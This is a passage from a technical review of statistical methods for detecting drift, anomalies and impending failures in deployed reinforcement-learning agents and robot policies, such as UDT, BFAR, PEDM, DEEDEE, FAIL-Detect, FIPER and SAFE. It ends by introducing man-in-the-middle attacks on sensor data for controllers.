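The *uniform degradation test* (UDT) raises an alarm when s falls below a threshold. The same weights are best for every size of drop, so operators don't have to choose a size in advance, as they do with CUSUM.

If the steps are independent, each weight is 1 divided by the variance of that step's reward, so the steadiest rewards count most. Correlation can make a weight negative. Suppose an episode has two steps whose rewards have variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.8. The weights are then 1.67 and −0.42. The second reward mostly reflects noise that it shares with the first, so subtracting part of the second reward cancels some of that noise.

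### How much the weights help

Real rewards are rarely normal. Without that assumption, UDT may not be the best possible test, but Greenberg and Mannor prove that with enough episodes it is at least as powerful as a test on the plain mean. With K episodes, they set the drop per step to ε/√K, because a fixed drop would become certain to be detected as K grows. The power of each test then approaches:

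- plain mean: Φ(q + εT/√(1ᵀΣ₀1))
- UDT: Φ(q + ε√(1ᵀΣ₀⁻¹1))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and q is the value at which this probability equals the permitted false-alarm probability. At 5 percent, q is −1.645. The amount that UDT adds to q is G times the amount that the mean adds, where:

G² = (1ᵀΣ₀⁻¹1)(1ᵀΣ₀1)/T²

This squared gain is never below 1, and it grows as the eigenvalues of Σ₀ become more unequal. If the steps are independent, these eigenvalues are their variances. The plain mean needs G² times as many episodes as UDT to reach the same power.

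For example, a delivery might have two independent steps, one on the open floor with a reward variance of 1 and one in the crowded packing area with a variance of 100.

- 1ᵀΣ₀⁻¹1 = 1/1 + 1/100 = 1.01
- 1ᵀΣ₀1 = 1 + 100 = 101
- G² = 1.01 × 101/2² ≈ 25.5

Over 100 deliveries, ε = 2 means that the reward at each step has fallen by 0.2. With a false-alarm probability of 5 percent, the plain mean then has a power of Φ(−1.645 + 4/√101), or 11 percent, and UDT has a power of Φ(−1.645 + 2√1.01), or 64 percent. The plain mean would need about 2,550 deliveries to reach 64 percent.

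The noisy second step causes the loss of power. A test that ignored that step would also have a power of about 64 percent. Greenberg and Mannor saw the same effect in HalfCheetah, where the later steps are noisy. In some scenarios, the standard tests detected more changes from the first 100 steps than from one or even ten complete episodes.

### When only part of an episode gets worse

UDT can miss a change that lowers rewards only at the end of a delivery, such as a slippery patch beside the packing station. In the example with correlated steps, the second reward has a negative weight, so a fall in that reward alone raises s and moves it away from the alarm threshold.

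The *partial degradation test* (PDT) assumes instead that some fraction of the steps get worse, without knowing which. Greenberg and Mannor set this fraction to 90 percent. If an episode has 40 steps, there are 91,390 ways to choose the 36 that get worse, and an exact test would have to consider them all. PDT takes a shortcut:

1. It subtracts the normal mean from each reward and multiplies the result by Σ⁻¹, which gives every step a score.
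2. It adds up the scores for each position in the episode across all the episodes.
3. It sums the lowest 90 percent of these totals and raises an alarm if the result is too low.

If the rewards are normal and the drop is small, PDT's power is close to the best possible.

The *mixed degradation test* (MDT) runs PDT alongside the plain mean and Hotelling's test, a classical test for any shift in the mean of a vector, up or down. Each test needs a stricter threshold to keep the overall false-alarm rate the same, so each becomes a little less sensitive. An appendix to the paper describes a version without Hotelling's test.

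### Setting the threshold by resampling episodes

A *bootstrap* estimates how much a result varies by chance by repeatedly drawing new samples from recorded data. The usual kind draws single observations, which would destroy the correlations within an episode. Greenberg and Mannor's version, *bootstrap for false-alarm rate control* (BFAR), draws whole episodes. In HalfCheetah, the monitor makes 40 checks per episode, and each check tests both the last 5 episodes and the last 50. BFAR sets its threshold as follows:

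1. The operators choose a limit, such as a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in 50 episodes.
2. The program draws 100 reference episodes at random, with repeats allowed, and joins them end to end. The first 50 provide the history that the longer window needs, and the other 50 simulate normal service.
3. It runs every test at every check and records the smallest p-value of the whole run. To calculate each p-value, an inner bootstrap measures how often resampled reference data of the same length give a result at least as low.
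4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. It sets the alarm threshold at the value that only 5 percent of the smallest p-values fall below.

Each simulated run produces 50 × 40 × 2 = 4,000 p-values for a single test. Dividing the 5 percent equally among them would leave 0.00125 percent for each, which is much stricter than necessary because neighbouring checks share nearly all their data. BFAR accounts for this overlap by simulating it.

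With B repetitions, the inner bootstrap cannot produce a p-value below 1/(B + 1). If more than 5 percent of the simulated runs reach this minimum, the threshold equals the minimum, and no p-value from real data can fall below it. The program checks for this, and the operators can then add repetitions or accept more false alarms. BFAR took about 30 minutes per environment and test on one processor core, and it only has to run once, before deployment.

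The 5 percent limit applies to each stretch of 50 episodes, so a monitor that keeps running will raise a false alarm about once every 1,000 episodes. The limit's accuracy also depends on the reference data, whereas an e-process has an exact guarantee if its assumptions hold.

### Experiments on three simulated robots

Greenberg and Mannor trained an agent for each of three standard simulations, froze it and changed its environment. They repeated each test 100 times.

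| | Pendulum | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Hold a pole upright | Run fast | Walk without falling |
| Steps per episode | 200 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Reference episodes | 3,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Episodes per test run | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Episodes in the two windows | 3 and 30 | 5 and 50 | 3 and 30 |
| Changes | Cost of effort, noise in actions, pole length, mass | Cost of effort, mass, gravity | Cost of effort, leg size |

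They first averaged the rewards over short intervals, which reduced a HalfCheetah episode from 1,000 values to 40 and the covariance matrix from 500,500 distinct entries to 820.

When nothing had changed, every test raised a false alarm in close to 5 percent of runs, although the rewards were clearly not normally distributed. The new tests detected every increase in the penalty for effort in all three simulations and every case of added noise in Pendulum, usually within a few episodes. The plain mean, CUSUM and Hotelling's test rarely detected these changes. In Pendulum, the plain mean missed the decline even when the penalty for effort was three times as large as before.

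The cost of effort is an easy case for UDT. It is part of the reward formula, so raising it changes neither the physics nor the behaviour of a frozen agent. For the warehouse robot, this would be like a rise in the price of electricity. Changes to gravity, mass or body shape are better tests of whether the monitor can detect altered surroundings, and the results for those changes were more mixed.

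Changing the pole length in Pendulum shows how the weights can help or hurt detection. Reward variance at some steps is up to 100,000 times that at others, so a few low-variance steps dominate the weighted sum. When Greenberg and Mannor shortened the pole, the rewards at these steps fell and the weighted tests raised alarms, even though the average reward had risen. When they lengthened it, some rewards fell but the heavily weighted ones rose slightly. UDT failed, and PDT could not overcome such unequal weights either. MDT still worked because it includes the plain mean. It was the only test that worked in every scenario, which makes it the safest choice for operators who don't know what kind of change to expect.

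Using both a short and a long window also helped. In HalfCheetah, the short window quickly detected a 30 percent rise in the penalty for effort, but only the long window could detect a 10 percent rise.

The comparison doesn't show that running sums are a poor choice. Greenberg and Mannor applied CUSUM to individual steps, each divided by its standard deviation, which ignores the correlations between steps. They did not try applying CUSUM to weighted episode scores, a combination that might have the advantages of both methods.

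Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, tested a simpler reward monitor on HalfCheetah. They applied eight mild disturbances, such as 1 percent sensor noise or 10 percent stronger gravity, to each of 21 frozen agents. The monitor averaged rewards over 300 steps and raised an alarm when the average was more than three standard deviations from its baseline. It detected 44.0 percent of the 168 cases, while a monitor that used only observations and actions detected 89.3 percent.

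Both figures may be too high because Hafez and colleagues did not measure false alarms on separate undisturbed runs. About 720 overlapping windows followed each disturbance. If their averages were normally distributed, about two would cross the threshold by chance, and each crossing would count as a detection.

### Comparing paths instead of rewards

A change in the surroundings can alter an agent's route before it has much effect on the reward. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (Lee and Shim, 2025) compares the sequences of states that an agent visits. One of its measures is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. If the warehouse robot normally passes through aisles A, B, C and D but now takes A, C, E and D, the distance is 2.

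Lee and Shim's first experiment used a maze of 25 squares, in which the agent moved in its chosen direction 80 percent of the time and otherwise slipped sideways. They added four levels of random noise to these probabilities and generated 1,000 episodes at each level. They measured how far each episode departed from the best path, then used Welch's t-test to compare the average distance before and after the change.

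They tried ten measures of distance or similarity on eight changes: four noise levels, each with a deterministic and a random policy. Three measures detected all eight:

- the Levenshtein ratio, which adjusts for the lengths of the sequences
- Jaro–Winkler similarity, which gives extra credit for a matching start
- a similarity score based on dynamic time warping, which can align sequences that move at different speeds

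The least sensitive measure detected five. Lee and Shim report no false alarms in ten comparisons per measure, but a test with a 25 percent false-alarm rate would still have about a 6 percent chance of passing all ten. The p-values for real changes, some as low as 10⁻⁶³, are also too small, because the method treats several overlapping sections of each path as separate observations.

The size of the distance did not reliably indicate the size of the change. With the deterministic policy, the average Levenshtein distance was 2.65 without noise and 2.75, 2.19, 3.05 and 2.73 at the four noise levels. A monitor that raised alarms only when the distance grew would have missed the second level.

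The second experiment used CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Lee and Shim raised gravity in seven steps, and two of the similarity measures detected all seven. However, they trained a new agent for each level of gravity, so the differences could come from retraining as well as from gravity. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the method would detect a change in a frozen agent's surroundings. Unlike the maze experiment, it didn't require a known best path, because Lee and Shim compared episodes directly with one another.

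### Agents that learn to cooperate

When several agents share one reward, a change in their surroundings can disrupt their coordination. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests a reward monitor called Patterns of Past Rewards (PPR) on two such agents. The speaker sees the goal's colour and sends a message to the listener, which sees the landmarks and moves. Both receive a reward based on the listener's distance from the goal. Halfway through 40,000 training episodes, the researchers either changed the landmarks' colours or made a different landmark the goal.

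After each episode, PPR carries out three steps:

1. It averages the total rewards of the last eight episodes.
2. It updates a running measure of how sharply this average is changing.
3. It compares the last ten values of that measure with earlier ones, using the largest gap between their cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic).

The alarm is raised only if the gap exceeds 0.92, which means that all ten recent values must lie above, or all below, more than 92 percent of the earlier ones. The researchers also tried leaving out step 2 and applying the test directly to the raw rewards. The table gives averages over three runs for each change.

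| | Delay after new goal, in episodes | Alarms before the change | Delay after new colours, in episodes | Alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPR | 251 | 10.7 | 262 | 8.3 |
| Without step 2 | 104 | 298 | 52 | 300 |
| Raw rewards | 18,424 (missed in two of three runs) | 0 | 4,178 (missed in two of three runs) | 0.3 |

The version without step 2 had the shortest delay, but this is weak evidence that it detected the change, because it had raised about 300 alarms in the 20,000 episodes before the change, or one every 67 episodes. At that rate, a false alarm would arrive about as soon as the supposed detections did. PPR raised an alarm only about once every 2,100 episodes before the change, so its delay of about 250 episodes is better evidence of real detection.

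PPR is sensitive to its settings. When it averaged ten episodes instead of eight, its delay in detecting the colour change rose from 262 to 1,100 episodes. The agents also kept learning throughout, so some of the early alarms may reflect real changes in their behaviour. PPR might perform quite differently with an agent that has stopped learning.

### The assumptions behind reward monitoring

According to Greenberg's plain-language summary, the 2021 method mainly assumes that the episodes are independent and identically distributed and that the reference data are valid. The method also needs a fixed policy and a reward that someone still measures after deployment.

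If an agent keeps learning, its rewards change even when its surroundings do not, and the reference data go out of date. *Position* (2026) argues that many deployed agents should never stop learning, because the world is too complex for any fixed policy they could store. On this view, a frozen agent suits only environments simple enough for its capacity and resources.

Detecting a fall in rewards requires measuring them while the agent is in use. A simulator provides a reward at every step, but a warehouse may record only completed deliveries and collisions. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), which describes a monitor for robots that handle objects, assumes a correct label of success or failure after each episode, which someone has to supply. If a person or a language model does the scoring, the scorer may become more lenient and hide a real decline, so *Who Drifted* (2026) tests the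 scorer separately from the system. An intruder who can alter the recorded rewards can also hide a decline. *Bayesian Online Non-Stationary Detection for Robust Reinforcement Learning* proposes a substitute reward calculated only from states and actions.

The method needs enough clean reference episodes. In single tests on HalfCheetah, Greenberg and Mannor found that 300 reference episodes were enough to control false alarms, and that 3,000 gave almost the same results as 10,000. A robot that makes 100 deliveries a day would need three days to record 300 episodes and 100 days to record 10,000. Averaging the rewards over intervals makes such small numbers possible, because it shrinks the covariance matrix that must be estimated and inverted from 1,000 × 1,000 to 40 × 40, which lowers the minimum number of episodes from 1,001 to 41. The method also assumes that all episodes have the same number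 of steps, which is not true of most deliveries.

As in the single test against reference data, faults during the reference period make the monitor less sensitive, here by lowering the alarm threshold.

BFAR assumes that episodes are independent. The simulations meet this assumption by design because every episode starts from a fresh random state, but in a warehouse, one crowded day can slow every delivery. Suppose that the scores of any two deliveries on the same day have a correlation of 0.1. The standard deviation of the average score for 50 deliveries from one day would then be about 2.4 times BFAR's estimate, because BFAR mixes episodes from different days. A single test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 percent would have an actual rate of about 25 percent.

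Monitors with mathematical guarantees have the same problem when their assumptions fail. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) applied e-detectors to real forecast streams, and the detectors raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The paper recommends that operators check for dependence and count how often the deployed monitor raises alarms on clean data.

The warehouse operators could resample whole days instead of single deliveries, which would preserve the correlation within each day. But 10,000 reference deliveries, at 100 a day, would then count as only 100 independent records.

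## Can observations and actions reveal trouble when no reward is available?

A robot trained to copy human demonstrations may never have had a reward, and many agents trained with rewards no longer receive them once they leave the simulator. Operators can still record what such an agent observes and does, and these records can be more informative than rewards. In Hafez and colleagues' test on HalfCheetah, a monitor of observations and actions detected about twice as many disturbances as a monitor of rewards.

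Researchers call this task *out-of-distribution detection*. The monitor has to decide whether new data come from a different distribution than the agent's training data.

### Strange readings and strange sequences

If the reference data contain no forklifts, one image of a forklift from the warehouse robot's camera is enough to reveal the difference. A sequence can also be unfamiliar even when every observation in it is familiar. For example, the robot has often been three metres along an aisle and often five metres along it, but never both within a tenth of a second.

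Nasvytis and colleagues group the causes by what they change. A *sensory anomaly*, such as dust on the lens, changes what the agent observes but not how its environment works, so it alters p(o | s) in the formula for a single step. A *semantic anomaly*, such as a slippery floor, changes how the environment responds to actions, which alters p(s′ | s, a).

Their benchmarks test whether a monitor can detect a strange sequence of readings when no single reading is strange. They trained agents in simulations with random noise and then, at a random moment in each episode, made the noise correlated over time. Each noise value then depended strongly on the value one or two steps earlier, but the noise was no larger than before. In some tests they added the noise to the observations, and in others to the state itself, which changes the dynamics.

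### Predicting the next state

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, use prediction errors. Their detector, PEDM, works as follows:

1. The researchers record 50 normal episodes and use 45 of them to train five neural networks. Each network predicts the next state from the present state and action, with a mean and a variance for every state variable.
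2. In service, the detector draws 200 possible next states from each network, or 1,000 in total.
3. It computes the squared error of each prediction and uses the smallest as the anomaly score.
4. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold based on the other five episodes.

Using the smallest error means that a step counts as normal if any one of the 1,000 predictions is close.

The usual measure of success is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen disturbed step has a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Haider and colleagues disturbed four simulated robots by changing their mass, altering their actions or pushing them. PEDM's AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.96 for severe disturbances. For minor ones, such as a 1 percent change in mass, it was between 0.47 and 0.58, close to guessing. Haider and colleagues consider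 this acceptable because the minor disturbances lowered the reward by 1 percent at most.

Observations can reveal disturbances that barely affect the reward. In CartPole, severe disturbances lowered the reward by only 2 percent because the policy compensated for them, but PEDM detected them with an AUROC of 0.96. PEDM takes the agent's action into account, so it can detect that the cart responds differently to the same push even if the pole stays upright.

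Choosing a threshold was harder. Haider and colleagues tried setting it at the highest error in the five validation episodes and measured performance with the *F1 score*, which is high only if most alarms are correct and most disturbed steps trigger an alarm. The score was 0.92 in CartPole but 0.60 in HalfCheetah. HalfCheetah's episodes are five times as long, so one extreme error is more likely to set the threshold too high.

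Averaging a predictor's errors can also reveal small changes. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System*, Gardille and Ahmad (2023) trained a simulated car to brake for obstacles and applied a t-test to the errors of a predictor, which should average zero if nothing has changed. The AUROC was 0.82 when they increased the car's acceleration by 10 percent, and 0.93 when heavy rain at sunset made its vision system overestimate distances. The test needed more than 50 steps, or five seconds, which is a long time during an emergency stop but a short time for detecting a change in the engine.

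### Summarising the last ten steps

PEDM evaluates each step separately, which makes correlated noise hard to detect. Because PEDM flags only large prediction errors, correlation can even help hide the noise by making successive noise values more alike and the errors smaller.

Nasvytis and colleagues' own detector, DEXTER, analyzes the last ten steps together. For each state variable, it computes hundreds of features, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest then scores how unusual the features are by counting the random splits needed to separate them from normal examples. DEXTER averages the scores across state variables.

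When the observation was pure noise, DEXTER's AUROC was 0.89 for one-step correlation and 0.83 for two-step correlation, while PEDM's was 0.51 and 0.50. A CUSUM run on DEXTER's scores raised an alarm after an average of 20 steps for one-step correlation and 28 for two-step correlation, while one run on PEDM's scores raised none before the episodes ended.

They set the CUSUM threshold for a false alarm in 1 percent of episodes, but the true rate may be higher. Their published procedure applies the reset to zero in service but not when setting the threshold. If normal scores merely fluctuate around their average, this roughly doubles the false-alarm rate, to 2 percent. The procedure also subtracts only the average normal score at each step, so the sum does not tend to fall while nothing is wrong, and longer episodes would produce more false alarms.

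Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replace DEXTER's features with just two for each state variable. One is the average of the ten values. The other measures how close the latest value is to the nine before it:

k = s · exp(−d/σ²)

Here d is the sum of the nine squared differences, and s and σ are settings. Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why these features respond to correlated noise even though neither measures correlation directly. One possible reason is that correlation makes d smaller. For uncorrelated noise with a variance of 1, each squared difference averages 2, so d averages 18. If each noise value has a correlation of 0.95 with the one before and the variance stays the same, d falls to about 4. With two-step correlation it falls only to about 11, which should be harder to detect.

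Training DEEDEE took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. The table shows averages of the AUROC figures that Aljaafari and colleagues report. Reacher is a simulated robot arm.

| | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise in observations (12 settings) | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Correlated noise in the state (12 settings) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
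| Minor disturbances to Reacher (5 settings) | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Severe disturbances to Reacher (5 settings) | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

PEDM works best when a severe disturbance makes the next state hard to predict, and the other two methods are better at detecting a pattern that develops over several steps. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the approaches.

However, the benchmark may inflate some of these figures. Each disturbance starts partway through an episode and continues to the end, so disturbed steps come later, on average, than normal ones. If a disturbance is equally likely to start at any point in the episode, a detector that scores steps only by elapsed time has an AUROC of about 0.83. On ten disturbances to Pusher, another simulated arm, nine of DEEDEE's scores lie between 0.83 and 0.85, and severity makes almost no difference. In Nasvytis and colleagues' CartPole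 tests, DEXTER averaged 0.75 on minor disturbances and only 0.62 on severe ones, although severe ones should be easier to detect.

Haider and colleagues observed the opposite effect. Some simpler detectors had AUROCs as low as 0.23, because the robot's brief opening movements were rarer in the training data than anything that came later. Timing cannot explain all the results, since DEEDEE reached 0.96 on one kind of correlated noise. A simple control would be to choose false starting times in undisturbed episodes and check that the AUROC is close to 0.5.

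### Is a learned dynamics model still model-free?

PEDM needs only recordings of the robot, not equations for it, but it still contains a model of how the robot moves. Whether it counts as model-free depends on what would go wrong if that model were inaccurate.

An inaccurate predictor reduces a monitor's power to detect faults, but it doesn't raise the false-alarm rate if the threshold is based on separate normal episodes. Suppose the predictor is usually wrong about the warehouse robot's next position by 30 centimetres. The threshold will allow for errors of that size, so false alarms stay rare, but the monitor will probably miss a wheel that slips by 10 centimetres.

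Aljaafari and colleagues apply a stricter standard, calling DEEDEE model-free because it doesn't learn how one state leads to the next. They contrast it with *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025), which trains generative models of the next state and sets a conformal threshold on their errors. A *conformal* threshold is based on the ranks of recorded scores, as in the single test against reference data, so its false-alarm limit holds even if the generative models are poor.

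The difference also affects what operators must record. A next-state predictor needs the actions and enough of the state to predict the next one. Haider and colleagues tested only tasks in which the agent observes the whole state. A warehouse robot may not see a person who is about to step out from behind a shelf, so even a good predictor will sometimes make large errors when there has been no drift or tampering.

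### Why unfamiliar does not mean failing

Operators usually want to know whether a robot is about to fail, and unfamiliar data are only indirect evidence of that. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated robot that put a drink can into a bin. It succeeded in 98 percent of normal episodes and in 84 percent of episodes in which the researchers raised its camera by 10 centimetres partway through. An operator who treated each alarm from a perfect detector of moved cameras as a prediction of failure would therefore be wrong 84 percent of the time.

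The same detector would miss every failure that happens with the camera in place. Another simulated robot, which had to assemble a frame and hang a tool on it, failed in 23 percent of episodes in which nothing had been changed. Its policy is *generative*, meaning that it draws each short sequence of actions at random from a learned distribution, so it can produce a bad grip in a familiar scene. Observations may become unfamiliar after the mistake, because the human demonstrations show only successes, but by then the robot may already have dropped the part.

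### FAIL-Detect: a threshold from successful episodes

Xu and colleagues' method, FAIL-Detect, needs no examples of failure, which are expensive to collect and never cover everything that can go wrong. It first reduces each moment of an episode to one number. The researchers tried several ways to do this, and the most reliable was a score they call logpZO:

1. An encoder, which the researchers train together with the policy, turns the camera images into a list of numbers. The detector adds the robot's own state, such as the position of its arms, to form the observation O.
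2. A second network trains on successful demonstrations to turn observations into random noise Z. It sees mixtures of O and Z and learns to predict the difference, Z − O.
3. In service, the detector adds the network's prediction to the new observation. The result is an estimate of Z, and the score is its squared length.

For familiar observations, the estimate should be no larger than ordinary random noise. It tends to be larger for unfamiliar ones, because the network has not learned how to convert them. The score doesn't have to be an accurate probability, because recorded scores determine the threshold.

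The threshold changes during the episode, since some parts of a task normally produce higher scores than others. Suppose operators have 38 successful episodes and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm:

1. They divide the episodes into two groups of 19.
2. From group A they calculate the average score at each moment and the largest ordinary deviation from it. Say these are 2.0 and 0.5 at second 3, and 4.0 and 1.5 at second 10.
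3. For each episode in group B, they subtract the average from the score at every moment, divide by the deviation, and keep the largest result. This gives 19 numbers.
4. They take the highest of the 19, say 1.4. The threshold is then 2.0 + 1.4 × 0.5 = 2.7 at second 3, and 4.0 + 1.4 × 1.5 = 6.1 at second 10.

A score of 5 triggers an alarm at second 3 but not at second 10.

A new successful episode that is exchangeable with those in group B has at most a 5 percent chance of causing a false alarm, by the same ranking argument as for a single test. This limit covers the whole episode, however often the monitor checks. A robot that makes 100 successful deliveries a day could still cause up to five false alarms a day, on average.

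Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks and two real ones, in which a two-armed robot folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that cause no alarm. Guessing gives 50 percent. With the best detection score for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on the real robot. An operator who has to choose one detection score in advance should expect somewhat less.

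Alarms often coincided with visible mistakes, such as a part slipping from the gripper. On average, the best scores raised alarms before a successful episode would have ended. STAC, an earlier method that compares successive batches of 256 sampled action sequences, usually raised its alarms after that point and took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 seconds for logpZO.

### FIPER: requiring two warnings

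In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) try to separate failures from harmless novelty. Their detector, FIPER, raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's actions are uncertain.

FIPER checks observations with two networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first network's output on successful episodes. A large gap between their outputs therefore indicates an unfamiliar observation.

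To score the actions, FIPER samples many possible action sequences and measures their *entropy*, which is low when they fall into a few clear groups. Variance would be misleading here because if half the sampled paths pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their variance is high even though each path may be good. FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps, so one odd moment rarely triggers an alarm.

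Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones. Each simulated task had 50 successful episodes for training and calibration, and each real task had 10. They compared three kinds of threshold and averaged the results over nominal false-alarm limits from 1 to 10 percent. The table gives alarm times only for detected failures, as a share of the maximum episode length.

| Threshold | Failures detected | Successes with a false alarm | Time of alarm |
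|---|---|---|---|
| Varies over time, set for the whole episode | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Constant, set for the whole episode | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Set separately for each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% |

The main comparison uses the last of these. In it, FIPER reached a balanced accuracy of 78 percent, against 69 percent for logpZO and 68 percent for STAC, and raised the earliest alarms of the three. But the conformal guarantee does not cover thresholds set separately for each time step, because each step adds another chance of a false alarm. More than a third of successful episodes triggered a false alarm.

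Even the thresholds with a guarantee produced false alarms more often than their nominal limits allowed. Some of the successful test episodes took place in altered conditions, which the guarantee does not cover. Ten calibration episodes are also too few, since even a threshold set at their highest peak score guarantees only a false alarm rate of at most 1 in 11, or 9 percent. For every method, Römer and colleagues picked the window length and threshold type that performed best on the test tasks, which probably makes all the figures somewhat optimistic.

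Requiring both warnings before raising an alarm misses more failures, which matters when failure is dangerous. With a constant threshold, FIPER detects 59 percent of failures and raises false alarms on 13 percent of successes. If either warning could trigger an alarm, it would detect 93 percent of failures but raise false alarms on 57 percent of successes.

### SAFE and SAFECAST: learning from failures

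A robot that follows written instructions may receive a new task every day, so a monitor that treats every new task as a sign of failure would be useless. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector for *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions. The detector is a small network, trained on both successful and failed episodes, that predicts failure from the values in the policy's last internal layer. It raises an alarm when its output crosses a conformal threshold like FAIL-Detect's.

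The researchers trained the detector on some tasks and tested it on others. In simulation, its average AUROC on new tasks was 0.78. Here the AUROC is the probability that a failed episode has a higher peak score than a successful one. The best alternative, which measured distance from the internal features of past successes and failures, reached 0.74, and a version of logpZO that also learned from failures reached 0.71. Measures based on the probability of each action token, borrowed from work on language models, reached only 0.54 to 0.62.

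Episode length probably explains little of SAFE's accuracy. It could explain some, because the version that reached 0.78 adds up its score over time, and Römer and colleagues found that STAC, which does the same, detected failures largely because failed episodes last longer. But SAFE's other version, which does not simply add up its scores, reached 0.77.

SAFE can raise an alarm early in an episode, potentially before a human observer would say the robot had failed. In several of the illustrated examples, however, the alarm followed a visible error, such as a missed grasp or a dropped object.

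In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) keep SAFE's design but change its data. They add unrelated objects to the scene, reword the instructions, or do both. They then rerun the policy and use the resulting episodes for training, calibration or both. Their test episodes involve further changes, including new objects, clutter and different lighting.

The F1 score, here for whole episodes, rose with every policy they tested:

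| | SAFE | SAFECAST | An alarm in every episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Real robot, π0 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Real robot, π0-FAST | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

π0, π0-FAST and OpenVLA are vision-language-action models. The last column shows why an F1 score needs a baseline. When most episodes fail, an alarm in every episode is correct most of the time. On the real robot with π0, that useless rule had a higher F1 score than SAFECAST. Rajaprakash and colleagues also report that the AUROC improved in all four settings, but they calculate it from only nine thresholds. Their method gives constant alarms a score of 0 instead of 0.5, so their figures are not comparable with those in the SAFE paper.

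The four methods differ most in the data they need:

| | Episodes needed in advance | What it reads | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | Successes | Encoded images and robot state, for its best score | Four simulated and two real, with a separate policy for each |
| FIPER | Successes (10 to 50 per task) | Encoded images and many sampled actions | Three simulated and two real, with a separate policy for each |
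| SAFE | Successes and failures | The policy's last internal layer | Two simulated benchmarks and 13 real tasks, some of them new to the detector |
| SAFECAST | Successes and failures, including episodes with altered scenes or instructions | The policy's last internal layer | Simulated and real handling of objects under altered conditions |

For its real-robot tests, SAFE collected 30 successful and 30 failed episodes on each of 13 tasks, or 780 in total. Collecting that many would be expensive for a single warehouse, although a manufacturer could spread the cost over many customers. Simulation may reduce the cost. Rajaprakash and colleagues found that a detector trained in simulation and calibrated on real episodes did better than one trained on real episodes alone.

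As tested, each of the four methods uses the policy's encoder, its internal layers, or repeated samples of its actions. An outsider who can only watch the robot would have to train a separate encoder and do without the sampled actions.

### When conditions change after calibration

A conformal threshold limits false alarms only while new successful episodes resemble the calibration episodes. Xu and colleagues changed the conditions of two real-robot tasks. One started with a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar blue spatula on the table, and the other used a green towel. With thresholds calibrated under normal conditions, most methods raised many more false alarms, and some flagged nearly every successful episode. In simulation, the same kind of threshold still worked well after the camera moved.

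Xu and colleagues suggest that the real robot's successes were worse in the new conditions, with slow or jerky movements, and that some might deserve to count as failures. The alarms would then be useful warnings, but their rate was no longer the 5 percent the operators had chosen.

A change can also make scores too low. If the camera freezes on an image of an empty aisle, each new observation looks familiar, and a monitor that scores only the latest images may not raise an alarm while the robot drives without a current view of the aisle. The false-alarm guarantee does not limit how often the monitor misses failures.

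Xu and colleagues found that recalibrating with successful episodes from the new conditions helped on the real robot. But operators have to collect those episodes while the old threshold is unreliable. Slow or jerky movements will also count as normal under the new threshold if the new successes contain them.

SAFECAST prepares for changes in advance, but its designers have to guess which changes will occur. Mixing conditions in the calibration data also weakens the guarantee. Suppose half the calibration episodes come from tidy aisles and half from cluttered ones, and clutter produces higher scores. A threshold that limits false alarms to 5 percent overall could then produce almost none in tidy aisles and 10 percent in cluttered ones. If every aisle becomes cluttered, the overall false-alarm rate doubles.

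If someone can label the outcome of each episode, operators can also keep updating the monitor after deployment, as in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*. They could use the same labels to test the failure rate directly, as in the failed-delivery example, but that test can raise an alarm only after enough deliveries have failed.

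## Can a controller detect falsified sensor data without a model of its plant?

All of these monitors depend on sensor readings that may be false. In a *man-in-the-middle attack*, an intruder takes over the connection between a controller and its *plant*, the machine or process it controls. The intruder sends the controller readings that look normal and replaces its commands with ones meant to damage the plant. Rani and Franceschetti cite the Stuxnet malware, which attacked a uranium-enrichment facility in Iran, as an example of the harm that attacks on such systems can do.

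How hard the false readings are to detect depends on what the intruder knows. Rani and Franceschetti (2023), in *Detection of Man-in-the-Middle Attacks in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three cases:

- In a *replay attack*, the intruder records genuine readings and plays them back later.
- In a *statistical-duplicate attack*, the intruder knows exactly how the plant behaves and simulates it.
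- In a *learning-based attack*, the intruder starts with no knowledge, listens for a while, and then generates readings from an estimate of the plant's behaviour.

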